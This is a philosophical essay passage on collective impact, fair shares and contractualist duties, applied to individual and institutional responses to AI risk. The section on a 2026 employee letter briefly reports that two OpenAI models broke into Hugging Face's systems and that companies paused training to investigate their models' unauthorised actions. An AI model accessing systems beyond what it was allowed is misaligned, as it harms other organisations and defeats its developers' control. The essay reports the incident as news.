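Some joint efforts may have no threshold. *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023) discusses an example of Parfit's in which ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert. Ten thousand other people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, and the driver will share the water equally among the men. One more pint gives each man a single extra drop, too little to notice, although all the pints together would relieve everyone's thirst. If one drop never makes any man feel better, the chance of making a difference is zero, and Kagan accepts that his simple sum cannot explain why anyone should contribute. According to Budolfson, Kagan concludes that every real case does have thresholds, while Nefsky disputes his argument.

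The desert example is less of a problem for AI risk than it may seem. A drop of water that nobody can feel may do no good, but a reduction in the chance of death can be valuable even if nobody notices it. A legislature also either passes a law or does not, so there must be a point between no pressure and overwhelming pressure at which the result changes.

Other philosophers reject the first step of the inefficacy argument and say that people can have a duty to join even if they make no difference. Christopher Kutz holds that people take part in a joint project if they act intending to do their part in it. If the project succeeds, they can say "we did it", and he thinks this gives them a moral reason to join. On this view, the nurse could have a reason to march even if her marching wouldn't affect whether the protest succeeds.

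Nefsky replies that someone who thinks her pint of water is useless will not see how pouring it in could count as doing her part. If it counts only because it expresses solidarity, she could keep the water and hold up a supportive banner instead. Kutz's account therefore doesn't explain why she should give the men the water they need.

A simpler view, from Wieland and van Oeveren, is that people take part whenever they add to the quantity that matters, such as the water in the cart. Nefsky tests this view with a case in which a vending machine sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. Three walkers want to feed two starving hikers. One has a $5 bill, another a $10 bill and the third a quarter. Together, the first two can buy three bars, and adding the quarter wouldn't buy a fourth. The third walker would add to the money in the machine, but hardly anyone thinks she has a strong reason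 to put in her quarter. Adding to a total doesn't seem to matter unless the addition can help.

Nefsky concludes that any good answer must show how a contribution could help to bring about the result, and she thinks it can help without making the difference between success and failure. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, gives the example of a woman who votes for Hillary Clinton. The woman feels that she is making progress towards a Clinton victory, although she doesn't imagine that her vote will decide the election. Nefsky thinks the voter is right. A vote can help while the result is still open, whereas adding a quarter to $15 cannot help if $15.25 buys no more than $15.

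This account fits how many people think about protest, but it is hard to turn into a measure of how much anyone should do. Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that the account fails by Nefsky's own standards. Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, raise a practical difficulty. People have to choose between causes and between ways of supporting them, so they need to know which contribution they have most reason to make. Nye and colleagues argue that the strength of a person's reason to contribute must be proportional to the expected benefit, even if the person joins out of fairness, virtue or solidarity. They recommend organising unions, lobbying, or getting supporters to vote in a close election rather than arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

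The table supports the emphasis on organising. If 420,000 people are forecast to march, one extra marcher saves half a life in expectation. An organiser who brings 10,000 extra people saves about 16,000 lives in expectation, or 1.6 per extra marcher, because each new marcher brings the crowd closer to the size at which the next one is likely to matter. If the nurse is good at persuading colleagues, she may do more by recruiting them than by marching herself.

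### What citizens and consumers are responsible for

In *It's Not My Fault*, a 2005 paper on climate change, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that people have no duty to forgo a Sunday drive in a fuel-hungry car, because one drive will not make global warming any worse. He thought that governments have to solve the problem and that citizens should press them to do it. By the same reasoning, the nurse may keep using her chatbot while she campaigns for stricter laws on the company that makes it.

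Galvin and Harris (2014) also think that individual powerlessness is a serious problem for moral theory. They argue that it defeats both Kagan's appeal to expected value and Thomas Pogge's claim that people who add to climate change violate the rights of the world's poor.

But pressing a government is a joint effort too. If one drive is too small to matter, one letter may be too, and then Sinnott-Armstrong would lose the duty he accepts as well as the one he rejects. He could reply that billions of car journeys affect the climate, while a representative may receive only a few hundred letters about AI, so one letter is a much larger share of the total. This is plausible, but it defends the duty to write on the grounds that a letter might make a difference, and the same test would have to apply to the drive.

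Persson and Hedlund (2021), in *The future of AI in our hands?*, ask how far individuals are responsible for steering AI through their choices as citizens and consumers. They take five principles from the debate about climate change:

- **Effectiveness** gives most responsibility to governments, large companies and international organisations. Persson and Hedlund leave open whether asking individuals to act would help at all.
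- **Equality** can mean that everyone should have the same responsibility, which is unrealistic when knowledge and power are so unequal, or that responsibility should go to whoever can make the benefits and risks of AI more equal.
- **Desert** gives more responsibility to people who create the risks, including those who work on AI.
- **Need**, which they understand as vulnerability to the effects of AI, might excuse vulnerable people from the work. But that could also deprive them of a say, so Persson and Hedlund favour giving them some responsibility.
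- **Ability** gives more to people with relevant knowledge, money or power, since no one can have a duty to do what they cannot do.

Persson and Hedlund add that responsibility has to come with influence, because it makes little sense to tell people they are responsible for something but have no say in it. They also point out that ability can change. If there is good reason for vulnerable people to help steer AI, they may have a duty to learn more about it, and others may have a duty to help them.

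On most of these principles, the researcher and the shareholder have more responsibility than the nurse. She has some as a citizen exposed to the risk, but little power to do anything about it. Persson and Hedlund do not address whether she must give up her chatbot or join a march. Their principles help divide up work that someone ought to do, but they don't show that her part would have any effect. How to divide the burden when most people do nothing is a further question of fairness.

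### A letter with 1,300 signatures

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow automated AI development. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They were worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Days before, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

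A first-day copy of the list of signatures, posted by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Within a week, Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324. The last of these signatures probably changed nothing. At most, one of them took the total past a round number that then appeared in a headline.

But some signatures matter more than others, unlike the pints of water. Amodei signed, and so did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Tyler Johnston, who runs a group that monitors AI companies, told Nolan that such strong agreement among bitter rivals was striking. The first well-known signatory from a company may therefore add far more than the hundredth junior one. If the researcher leads a team from which nobody has signed, outsiders could learn something new from her signature, and her colleagues could find it easier to sign.

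Some later events were in line with the signatories' concerns. In September Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions, partly in response to such worries. Yet OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that when Amodei called on the industry to slow down in September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The break-in at Hugging Face may explain these responses better than the letter does. Even if the letter helped, nobody can tell whether 1,000 signatures would have worked as well as 1,324.

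### Leaving a chatbot and joining a march

A campaign to leave a particular chatbot pressures a company by reducing its income. If the nurse cancels her subscription, the company certainly loses $240 a year, but it is uncertain whether it will do anything differently. Budolfson's account of the beef trade suggests how a lost sale can fail to change a producer's decisions. Ranchers decide how many cattle to raise based mainly on their land, their budget and the price of feed, so a tiny change in the price of beef hardly affects the size of their herds. An AI company that expects investors to value it at close to $2 trillion may be just as unresponsive to losing one subscriber, or even a million, who would together pay it $240 million a year.

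What people do after they leave also matters. If they switch to a rival's chatbot, the industry has as much money as before, and the campaign can reduce the risk only by rewarding a safer rival or making the first company change its practices. If they give up paid chatbots altogether, the industry loses the money, but companies learn less about which practices customers want. Budolfson thinks that a purchase with no effect on a company's income or output also can't make the buyer complicit by supporting the company, though the buyer may be complicit for other reasons.

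A march doesn't withhold income from anyone, so its effect depends on who notices it. If it would take hundreds of thousands of marchers to change a law and only 500 attend, none of them has a realistic chance of making the difference that day. But the march may attract reporters and new members, which would make a later march more likely to be large enough. For the nurse, joining an early march is therefore more like helping an organiser than like being the last person needed in a huge crowd. Its value depends on whether the movement grows, and a few hours spent on a group with no plan for growth might achieve nothing.

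### One company's delay

Because there are only a few leading AI companies, one company slowing down would have a much larger effect than one citizen marching, but the company would also have much more to lose by acting alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, although all would be better off if all cooperated. The July signatories wanted tools that would let every company slow down together.

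Anthropic nevertheless made a small move on its own. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's November announcement that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first large stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

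Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Anthropic is trying a different measure, which has a larger modelled effect. It will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. Lifland's group estimates that if this continued throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, it would delay a superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and AI able to do nearly all office work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay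 is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

A six-week pause may gain a few days, while a repeated two-week wait gains several weeks. The size of a sacrifice is therefore a poor guide to how much it achieves, which depends on where in the process it falls. The estimates are medians from very uncertain models, and they measure only lost time, not the benefit of a better-protected and better-aligned model, which was Amodei's main reason for the delay. A reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the pause was just a natural gap between training runs, in which case even the few days would be doubtful.

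The models also leave out any influence on other companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practices made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei has a motive to believe this, since it supports his case for building AI at all, and he gives no figures.

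If he is right, though, someone with rare skills can have far more influence as a job candidate than as a marcher. Suppose a company would change a practice once enough candidates had complained about it, and the number needed is equally likely to be anything from one to ten. If the engineer were one of the first ten to turn down a job there and give that reason, he would have a one-in-ten chance of triggering the change. The change might be minor, but each marcher in the original protest had only a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome.

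## Fair shares when others do nothing

Most people will do nothing about AI risk, and the few who act have to decide whether they owe more as a result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a research programme to make AI safe costs $50 billion a year and that a billion affluent adults ought to pay for it. Each would pay $50 a year if they all contributed, but if only one in a thousand did, each contributor would have to pay $50,000 a year to fund the whole programme.

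| Share of the billion who pay | Raised at $50 each | Cost to each payer of finishing the programme |
|---|---|---|
| everyone | $50 billion | $50 |
| one in ten | $5 billion | $500 |
| one in a hundred | $500 million | $5,000 |
| one in a thousand | $50 million | $50,000 |

A fair share is what a person would have to contribute if everyone who ought to contribute did. Here it is $50. Taking up the slack means contributing more than that because others contribute less. Singer thinks people must take up the slack as long as it does enough good. The nurse could hardly pay $50,000 out of a salary of $60,000, but under his strong principle she might have to pay $5,000.

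### Murphy's compliance condition

The philosopher Liam Murphy would limit her to $50 however few people pay. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he regards the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much as little more than a defence of the status quo. He thinks utilitarianism's real fault is that it makes unfair demands on people who obey it while others don't. Under his compliance condition, morality may not demand more of someone who does her part than it would if everyone did theirs. In the full version, which Mogensen quotes, she can be required to lower her expected well-being only to the level it would have "if there were to be full compliance from that point on".

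In *Partial Compliance Theory*, Kugelberg and Stemplowska trace this to Murphy's view that the duty to help belongs to the whole group of people who can help, and each member owes only a fair share. If the nurse's neighbour refuses to pay, the neighbour's $50 remains the neighbour's responsibility. Unlike a force of nature, which people have to work around, the neighbour is a moral agent who could still pay.

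Suppose the AI risk programme would lower everyone's chance of dying by one percentage point, which was worth $50,000 to the nurse on the figures used earlier. When hardly anyone pays, she is already about $50,000 worse off than under full compliance, before she gives anything. Read literally, the full version of the condition would then have the odd result that she need not give even $50. Murphy adds that all other aspects of her situation are to stay the same, which may rule out this reading. The difficulty hardly arises for famine relief, because donors don't depend on the relief for their own safety.

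### Cohen on incentives and responsibility

L. Jonathan Cohen had defended a looser limit in 1981. Pomona College's *Shared Responsibility* (2021), a teaching page on his paper, begins with the argument that if people must make up for one another's failures, anyone tempted to keep her money can tell herself that others will pay instead and nobody will suffer. Cohen took such effects on incentives as a reason to think a moral rule mistaken.

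Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, replies that people who don't do their share act wrongly even if others have a duty to take up the slack. They may still be tempted to rely on others. The temptation should be weakest when only one person in a thousand contributes, because nobody can then expect the contributors to cover everyone else's share. It is stronger for an AI company that expects charities to fund safety research on its models.

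Cohen also denied that people who have done their share let anyone die. Pomona College's *Cohen on responsibility* (2013) lays out the reasoning:

1. Singer's principle makes people responsible for making up for others' failures.
2. They can have this responsibility only if letting things happen is transitive. That would mean that if A lets B act, and B lets something happen, then A lets it happen.
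3. Letting things happen is not transitive.
4. So people are not responsible for making up for others' failures.

In Cohen's example, a ship's engineer lets the helmsman steer, and the helmsman lets the ship go off course. It does not follow that the engineer let it go off course. The example supports the third premise, but the second is doubtful. If the engineer sees rocks ahead and could shout a warning, he has his own reason to shout, whether or not he is responsible for what the helmsman lets happen.

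Cohen himself thought people should start from their fair share and sometimes do a bit more, without accepting an open-ended commitment to cover for everyone.

### Two children and a bystander who walks away

Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, describes two passers-by, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children. Each could save one child with little effort, but John refuses. If Jane never has to do more than her fair share, she may save one child and let the other drown. Horton reports that Murphy accepts this. Kugelberg and Stemplowska say Murphy allows exceptions in some special emergencies, but not in repeated ones. A safety programme that needs money every year is more like a repeated emergency.

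The case for taking up the slack starts from the child's need. If a fallen tree had kept John from the water, Jane would have to save both children, and the second child needs her just as much when John leaves by choice. Kugelberg and Stemplowska point out that one could accept Murphy's idea of a group duty and still divide it again whenever someone drops out. If ten children are drowning and five of the ten adults leave, each remaining adult would owe two rescues instead of one. Murphy has to fix the shares at a particular moment, but any moment seems arbitrary when people arrive at the pond one after another. Fixed shares also give the wrong answer if one adult quickly saves all ten children, because the other nine can't still owe a rescue each. So what a person owes already depends partly on what others do.

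Murphy's supporters may say that Jane should not suffer for John's failings. *fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008), a post on a philosophy blog, answers that the second child should not suffer for them either, and has much more to lose than Jane. The philosopher Anja Karnein separates what Jane owes the child from what John owes Jane. On this view, Jane must save the second child, but John is to blame for the unfairness and might owe her compensation. Finley agrees and says John wrongs both the child he abandons and the person who has to do his part.

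Finley takes a real example from the Mediterranean. After a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank off Lampedusa in 2013, Italy started a naval rescue programme that reportedly saved about 200,000 people in a year. Italy recognised a duty to rescue them but objected to paying alone, and asked the rest of the European Union for help.

People who don't do their fair share sometimes use one another as an excuse. In another of Finley's cases, six children are drowning and three swimmers could each save two easily, or three at most. One swimmer saves three while the other two, Smith and Jones, do nothing. Jones says that Smith would never have helped, so the first swimmer would have had to save three even if Jones had helped. Finley holds both Smith and Jones responsible, because each ignored good reasons to help and their refusals together created the extra work. Two governments that each refuse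 to fund AI safety because the other won't would be in the same position.

Finley also assumes that people have some freedom to choose which rescues to support. An adult who gives her fair share to malaria prevention instead of AI safety may therefore have done her part. If many of the 999 in 1,000 who don't pay for the programme do something comparable for other causes, the figures overstate how many people are shirking.

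### How much slack to take up

Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, asks the same question about states, for example when some countries exceed fishing quotas that would protect the stock if everyone kept to them. According to Kugelberg and Stemplowska, he thinks justice does not require those who complied to do more, because responsibility stays with those who didn't, though the compliers may have a humanitarian obligation to step in. Kugelberg and Stemplowska reply that we don't normally refuse to help victims of wrongdoing just because the wrongdoer is responsible. This is a good reason for Jane to save the second child, but it doesn't show that a donor must pay $50,000.

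Finley describes a middle position held by Michael Ridge, who thinks that rescuers and the people they rescue should share the burden that shirkers leave. Suppose only one adult in ten pays for the AI programme, leaving it $45 billion short. If the payers covered half the shortfall, each would pay $275, compared with $50 if they covered none of it and $500 if they covered it all. The people at risk would bear the danger that remained. Finley objects that people in need don't have to carry part of a duty that others owe them. The proposal is also hard to apply to AI risk because the payers are themselves among the people at risk, so they would both pay extra and bear the remaining danger.

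Horton's solution is to treat unfairness as one consideration among others. Murphy had argued that a demand to take up the slack is not unfair in the ordinary sense, since it applies to everyone equally. Horton compares the demand to that of a prison warden who promises extra rations for a month's extra work and then demands a second month. The warden would be unfair even if he treated every prisoner that way. But the objection to an unfair demand is weak when the extra burden is small and stronger when it is large. Jane must save the second child because that is easy and a life is at stake. The nurse might have to pay $500, but could refuse to pay $50,000 even if it would do great good.

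This is the most plausible of these views, though it gives no exact limit. People can take up some of the slack without taking up all of it. If a million people paid $500 each, they would raise $500 million, ten times their combined fair shares. That would cover only 1 percent of the budget, but it might still fund useful research.

Many people who don't contribute sincerely think the risk is negligible. If they have considered the evidence carefully and are mistaken, they may not be to blame, which makes them more like the fallen tree than like John. Murphy and Miller rely on the idea that people who fail to contribute are responsible for their failure. That reason for a limit is weaker when the shortfall comes from honest disagreement, so the nurse might owe more if her neighbour is mistaken rather than selfish.

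### When the scarce input is skill

Money is easy to divide, but the engineer can't contribute a thousandth of his expertise. Suppose the programme needs 10,000 researchers and 100,000 people could learn to do the work. If they shared the work equally, each would give a tenth of a forty-year career, or four years. But each would spend a year retraining and leave soon after becoming useful.

It would be more efficient for 10,000 people to move permanently and for everyone else to compensate them. The engineer would lose $760,000 over ten years, an average of $76,000 a year. Compensating 10,000 such researchers would cost $760 million a year, or 76 cents from each of the billion adults. With full compliance he would sacrifice almost no money, although he would still lose work he likes and his partner would still have to move. In reality nobody is offering to make up his salary, so Murphy's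 condition would excuse him from the financial loss. Those who think he should take up the slack might require him to move anyway, if he could save enough people.

A fair share of skilled work can therefore be defined if it is measured by sacrifice instead of output. Murphy's dissertation, *Fair Morality*, defends a "principle of equal demands" and treats it as unfair that people with unusual abilities may have to sacrifice more even when everyone complies. Finley similarly says that someone who can save two children as easily as another person saves one should save two. By that standard, if the researcher can move to a safety team without retraining or losing much pay, she owes more safety work than the engineer.

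However, when only one person can do a job, other people's compliance would not reduce her share of it. If only the researcher knows that her company has faked a safety test, her share of revealing it is the whole task. Compensation could make her sacrifice fairer, but nobody else could take her place. A version of Cohen's worry about incentives also applies here, since people might avoid learning about AI if doing so would increase their obligations.

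### Why the limit fails for the far future

In famine relief, each person has less to do as more people comply. Mogensen argues that the reverse holds for duties to the far future. In the saving model described earlier, each generation ought to save 97.5 percent of its output, assuming all later generations do the same. At that rate, the nurse would have $1,500 a year to live on. If the next generation were to consume everything, there would be little reason to save so much. Full compliance produces the extreme demand, so a limit based on full compliance gives no protection against it.

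The same is true of preventing extinction. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk is worth 160 times as much if the risk per century falls from 20 to 0.1 percent after two centuries as it is if the risk stays at 20 percent. If later people brought about that fall by doing their duty, they would make efforts today far more valuable.

People alive today might answer that earlier generations neglected their duties too. If those generations had saved more and been more careful with dangerous technology, we would be richer and face less danger now. So if we did everything the future requires, we would end up worse off than if everyone had always complied.

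Mogensen replies that Murphy's condition is purely forward-looking, as the words "from that point on" show. Its justification is that a neglected duty still belongs to the person who neglected it, which does not apply to the dead because they can no longer carry out their duties. Cohen's argument also fails here, since nothing we do now can tempt the dead to contribute less. Mogensen accepts that someone may yet find a good reason to count past neglect.

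The argument is much weaker if only living people count. Suppose another $1 billion would lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, each life saved in expectation would cost $100. Counting only people alive today, each would cost $125 million, so the money would do far more good elsewhere. The programme's budget therefore has a limit when only living people count, and each person's share of it falls as more people pay. Even at $1 trillion a year, full compliance by a billion people would bring each share down to $1,000 a year.

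Later compliance by others still matters a little to people alive today, because someone who survives one period of danger may die in the next. Suppose a person with 40 years left to live survives the next two years but then faces a 10 percent risk of death in each of four further two-year periods. Her chance of surviving all four is about 66 percent. If others removed those later risks, surviving the first two years would be worth about 1.5 times as much, not 160 times.

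Past neglect of AI safety also differs from the neglect Mogensen discusses, because most of the people responsible are still alive. Companies and governments that ignored the problem for ten years can still act, so under Murphy's condition they keep their duties. But some effects of the delay may be irreversible, such as the release of a dangerous model that anyone can copy. If such effects raised the programme's cost from $20 billion to $50 billion, the nurse's fair share would rise from $20 to $50.

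### When those who fail to help add to the danger

John leaves the second child no worse off than if he had never passed the pond. But some people who do nothing to reduce AI risk are also increasing it, like a bystander who throws more children into the water while others carry out rescues. The theory of fair shares was designed for the duty to help, and each person also has a separate duty not to harm. Companies that build dangerous systems therefore owe more than their fair share of the rescue.

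This makes "full compliance" ambiguous. If everyone obeyed every moral duty, nobody would build dangerous AI and the programme might be unnecessary, in which case the nurse's share would be zero. If everyone obeyed only the duty to help, some might still build it, and her share would be $50. Murphy's condition refers to compliance with the principle of beneficence, which suggests $50. That seems right, because people in danger need help just as much when someone else caused the danger. Kugelberg and Stemplowska compare five people whom an attacker deliberately infected with rabies and five who caught it by accident. All ten should have an equal chance of treatment in time.

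But Cohen's argument from incentives is stronger here. If donors spend $50 billion to lower the risk by one percentage point and companies respond by taking risks that raise it by one point, the donors have in effect paid for the companies' risk-taking. They would do better to spend some of the money campaigning for rules or a levy that made the companies pay. A levy would also fit Karnein's view that the complaint of unfairness is against those who left the burden to others.

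### Organising a group that can act

Sometimes nobody can do anything useful until a group forms. In one version of the pond case that Kugelberg and Stemplowska mention, all ten adults must work together to save even one child. If they don't, no child is saved, even though no adult has failed to do something she could have done alone. David Estlund thinks people in such cases can violate a requirement together even if none of them violates an individual one. Stephanie Collins instead holds that each person has a duty to take steps towards forming a group that can act, for example by calling the others over and offering to help.

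For the nurse, such a duty might mean supporting a tax of $50 on each of the billion adults, which would raise the whole $50 billion without making her pay for anyone else. But some people have to do more organising than others to get the tax agreed. If the nurse's time is worth $30 an hour, a strict limit of $50 would let her stop after one hour and forty minutes a year, while on Horton's view she might have to give several evenings.

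Organisations can bear burdens that would be too great for a person. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think the case for giving weight to the far future may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. An institution has no family holidays or friendships to give up. It can also coordinate many people and often has a much better chance of affecting the outcome, so its reason to act need not rest on a tiny probability. Legislators should set personal ties aside when making law, even though we accept that a nurse may favour her own children. Institutions can also last for generations, which could help solve the problem of later compliance.

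In 2022 the US government spent about $6 trillion, so the whole programme would take less than 1 percent of its budget, or about $190 for each of roughly 260 million American adults. People would still bear the cost, so it is misleading to say that governments can make the sacrifice instead of them. A company can likewise give up profits without suffering, but its employees and shareholders may lose income. Schmidt and Barrett acknowledge that institutions concerned with the long term might demand more of individuals, and claim only that excessive demands are less of a worry for institutions.

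Schmidt and Barrett are also cautious about how far into the future these duties extend. They find it plausible that institutions can improve people's lives over the next few thousand years, but claims about millions of years need more controversial assumptions. A duty of justice to future people may not include a duty to bring them into existence, since if humanity died out, no one would exist to have a complaint. Institutions have a clearer duty to protect people alive now, and reducing AI risk would also help them do that.

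Institutions can leave slack as well. A government might refuse to join an AI safety agreement because its rivals won't, just as Jones blamed Smith. Kugelberg and Stemplowska discuss whether states that have neglected their duties to refugees may force other states to fulfil theirs. A government that had ignored AI safety for years and then tried to impose an agreement on others would face the same difficulty. Its record would weaken its standing to complain but would not release the others from their duty to protect people.

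If governments still refuse to pay, private donors can't replace them. The shareholder's $45 million would run the $50 billion programme for about eight hours. He would do more good by spending the money on a campaign for public funding, if the campaign raised the chance of full funding for one year by more than 0.09 percentage points.

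## What no one could reasonably reject

Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon tests a principle by imagining everyone living by it and asking who would have good reason to object. On this view, the nurse may keep her money unless someone could reasonably reject a principle that lets her do so.

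Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* describes two limits on such objections. People may object only to what a principle does to them, so nobody can complain that it lowers total well-being. People also can't combine their complaints. If someone can either spare a hundred people a headache or save one man's life, each headache is compared with the death separately, and the man's complaint is stronger than any of the others.

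The rule against pooling forbids aggregation, which means adding up many people's small claims so that together they outweigh one person's large claim. The rule explains why nobody should leave Scanlon's Jones to his electric shocks for the sake of football viewers. *Longtermism and aggregation* (Curran, 2025) gives another common reason for the rule, which is that no one experiences the sum of a million small inconveniences, so no one could complain about it.

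The philosopher John Taurek went further in 1977. In his example, which Moreno (2022) retells in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, someone has enough medicine to save either five people or David, who needs all of it. Taurek saw no duty to save the five, because he thought there is nobody for whom it is better that five people survive instead of one. Scanlon avoided this conclusion by arguing that when everyone faces the same loss, an extra person can object to a rule under which her presence makes no difference. A contractualist can therefore save the greater number when claims are equally strong, but still can't let billions of weak claims outweigh a strong one.

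### The Rescue Principle

Scanlon thinks no one could reasonably reject what he calls the Rescue Principle. Under this principle, if people can prevent something very bad from happening to someone by making a slight or even moderate sacrifice, it is wrong not to do so. The person in danger would lose far more under a principle that let others ignore her than they would lose by helping.

This sounds milder than utilitarianism, but Ashford's claim that contractualism asks for about as much rests on the same comparison. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

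1. Many people face death or crippling poverty that others could prevent.
2. Each of them can object to a principle that lets well-off people stop giving before help reaches her.
3. A well-off person's objection to giving more is weaker, as long as she would lose much less than the person in need.
4. So someone could reasonably reject any principle that lets well-off people stop much earlier than that.

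The argument adds nothing up. At each step it compares one person who could give with one who needs help.

The usual reply, like Cullity's, is that we must judge a principle's burden over a whole life. Scanlon himself said that the limit on sacrifice should take account of what someone has already given, so that the principle cannot demand everything through a series of small sacrifices.

But the people in need have whole lives at stake too. Suppose the nurse gives $6,000 a year for 35 years to a charity that saves a life for every $4,000. She saves 52 people and gives up a tenth of her lifetime well-being, the equivalent of eight years. The charity then tells her about a five-year-old who will die without her help but would live to 80 with it. The child stands to lose 75 years, so his complaint is much stronger than hers, even if she counts everything she has ever given. To let her stop,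 a contractualist has to say that control over one's own life matters more than the well-being it brings. That claim is reasonable, but it restates the prerogative, and comparing complaints does not establish it.

Ashford's argument is hard to resist in the case of famine, but it is weaker for AI risk because of its second premise. No one can point to a particular child who will die unless the engineer changes career. He can only slightly improve people's chances of survival, and contractualists disagree about how strong a claim such an improvement creates.

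### Complaints before and after the event

Curran illustrates the disagreement with a disease that will kill exactly one person in a million, though nobody can tell who. A pill would prevent the death but make everyone who takes it feel sick, and each person would rather run the risk of dying.

Ex ante complaints depend on the risk each person faces beforehand. Judged this way, all million people have a complaint against handing out the pill, and nobody has a complaint against withholding it. Ex post complaints depend on the harm someone ends up suffering. Without the pill, someone will die, and that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone's complaint about nausea.

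Both approaches face objections. The ex ante approach lets the one person die only because nobody knows who it is, so a blood test that identified the person would reverse the verdict. The ex post approach forces a treatment on a million people who would all rather not have it. It may also forbid ordinary activities such as flying and building, which regularly kill people whose complaints outweigh anyone's interest in a faster journey or a cheaper house. This is one reason Ashford thinks contractualism would remain demanding even in a much better world.

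To avoid that result, many who favour the ex post approach discount each complaint by how unlikely the harm is. In Curran's example, a new flight path over an island with one inhabitant would save many passengers a lot of time but expose the islander to a tiny risk of death from a falling plane. Once we discount the islander's complaint, the airline may use the route.

### A career and a company

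Suppose the engineer's move into safety research would lower every living person's chance of death by one in a billion. Suppose also that a company builds a system with a 10 percent chance of killing each living person. The table compares the complaints of someone with 40 years left to live. Under "separate risks," each person lives or dies independently of everyone else, while under a "shared risk," either everyone dies or no one does.

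| | The engineer stays in his job | The company builds the system |
|---|---|---|
| Change in each person's chance of death | one in a billion | one in ten |
| Average loss of remaining life | 1.3 seconds | 4 years |
| Ex post, separate risks | about 8 people die whom he could have saved | about 800 million people die |
| Ex post, shared risk | 8 billion complaints of death, each discounted by 99.9999999% | 8 billion complaints of death, each discounted by 90% |

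On the ex ante approach, each person's claim on the engineer is for 1.3 seconds of expected life. At the rate the nurse would pay to avoid risk, that is worth half a cent. The engineer would give up $760,000 and work he likes by moving, so no one could reasonably reject a principle that lets him refuse. An aggregationist would add up the half-cents of 8 billion people, get $40 million and conclude that he should move.

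Each person's complaint against the company is 100 million times as strong as their complaint against the engineer. A shareholder who objects to a ban may lose a fortune but would still live well, while everyone else would lose a tenth of their remaining life on average if the project went ahead. The argument does not depend on adding complaints together. A single exposed person's complaint would be enough to make the project wrong, just as the claims of 8 billion people are not enough to create an obligation for the engineer.

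The company might answer that its system will also cure diseases. If Bostrom is right that superintelligence could give people 1,400 more years of life, almost everyone gains on average from a gamble with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and so they seem to have no ex ante complaint against it. But a principle that permits the gamble has to be compared with the alternatives. If a delay of a few years would cut the risk from 10 to 2 percent, people can object to the extra eight percentage points of risk, unless they would probably die while waiting. Whether it is acceptable to impose a bet on someone without her consent, even when the bet is good for her, is a further question.

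### When everyone dies together

The ex post approach would seem to favour the engineer's move if the risks were separate, because he would almost certainly save someone, and that person could say that she would have died without him. Curran argues that this reasoning fails for catastrophes. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research that halves a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill all 100 million people in a country. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the operation.

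Ex ante, Arthur must treat the patients, because each of them faces certain death without him, while funding the research would raise each member of the public's chance of survival by only one in two million. Ex post, the catastrophe either happens and kills 100 million members of the public, or doesn't happen and kills nobody. The expected number of deaths among the public is 100 if he treats the patients and 50 if he funds the research, but neither number could actually occur. Arthur therefore faces 100 million complaints of death, each discounted by 99.99995 percent. He cannot tell the patients that others would die if he saved them, because he is almost sure that nobody would.

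Many philosophers reject a total ban on aggregation. They would save ten people from paralysis instead of one from death, because paralysis is bad enough to be "relevant" to death, while a headache is not. Curran thinks this compromise doesn't support the AI research either. On her test, which is based on Alex Voorhoeve's work, a person's complaint is relevant to a stranger's only if she would be permitted to avoid her own harm instead of saving the stranger from his. A man who sees a child choking across a dangerous road ought to cross it, despite a tiny risk that a car will kill him. Tiny risks of death are therefore irrelevant to near-certain death, and Arthur may not add them up.

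Arthur's case involves people who are alive now. Earlier calculations suggested that the engineer might have a strong duty even if future people counted for nothing, because he would save eight living people in expectation. If Curran is right, that argument fails too, unless the engineer can make a difference that someone would notice.

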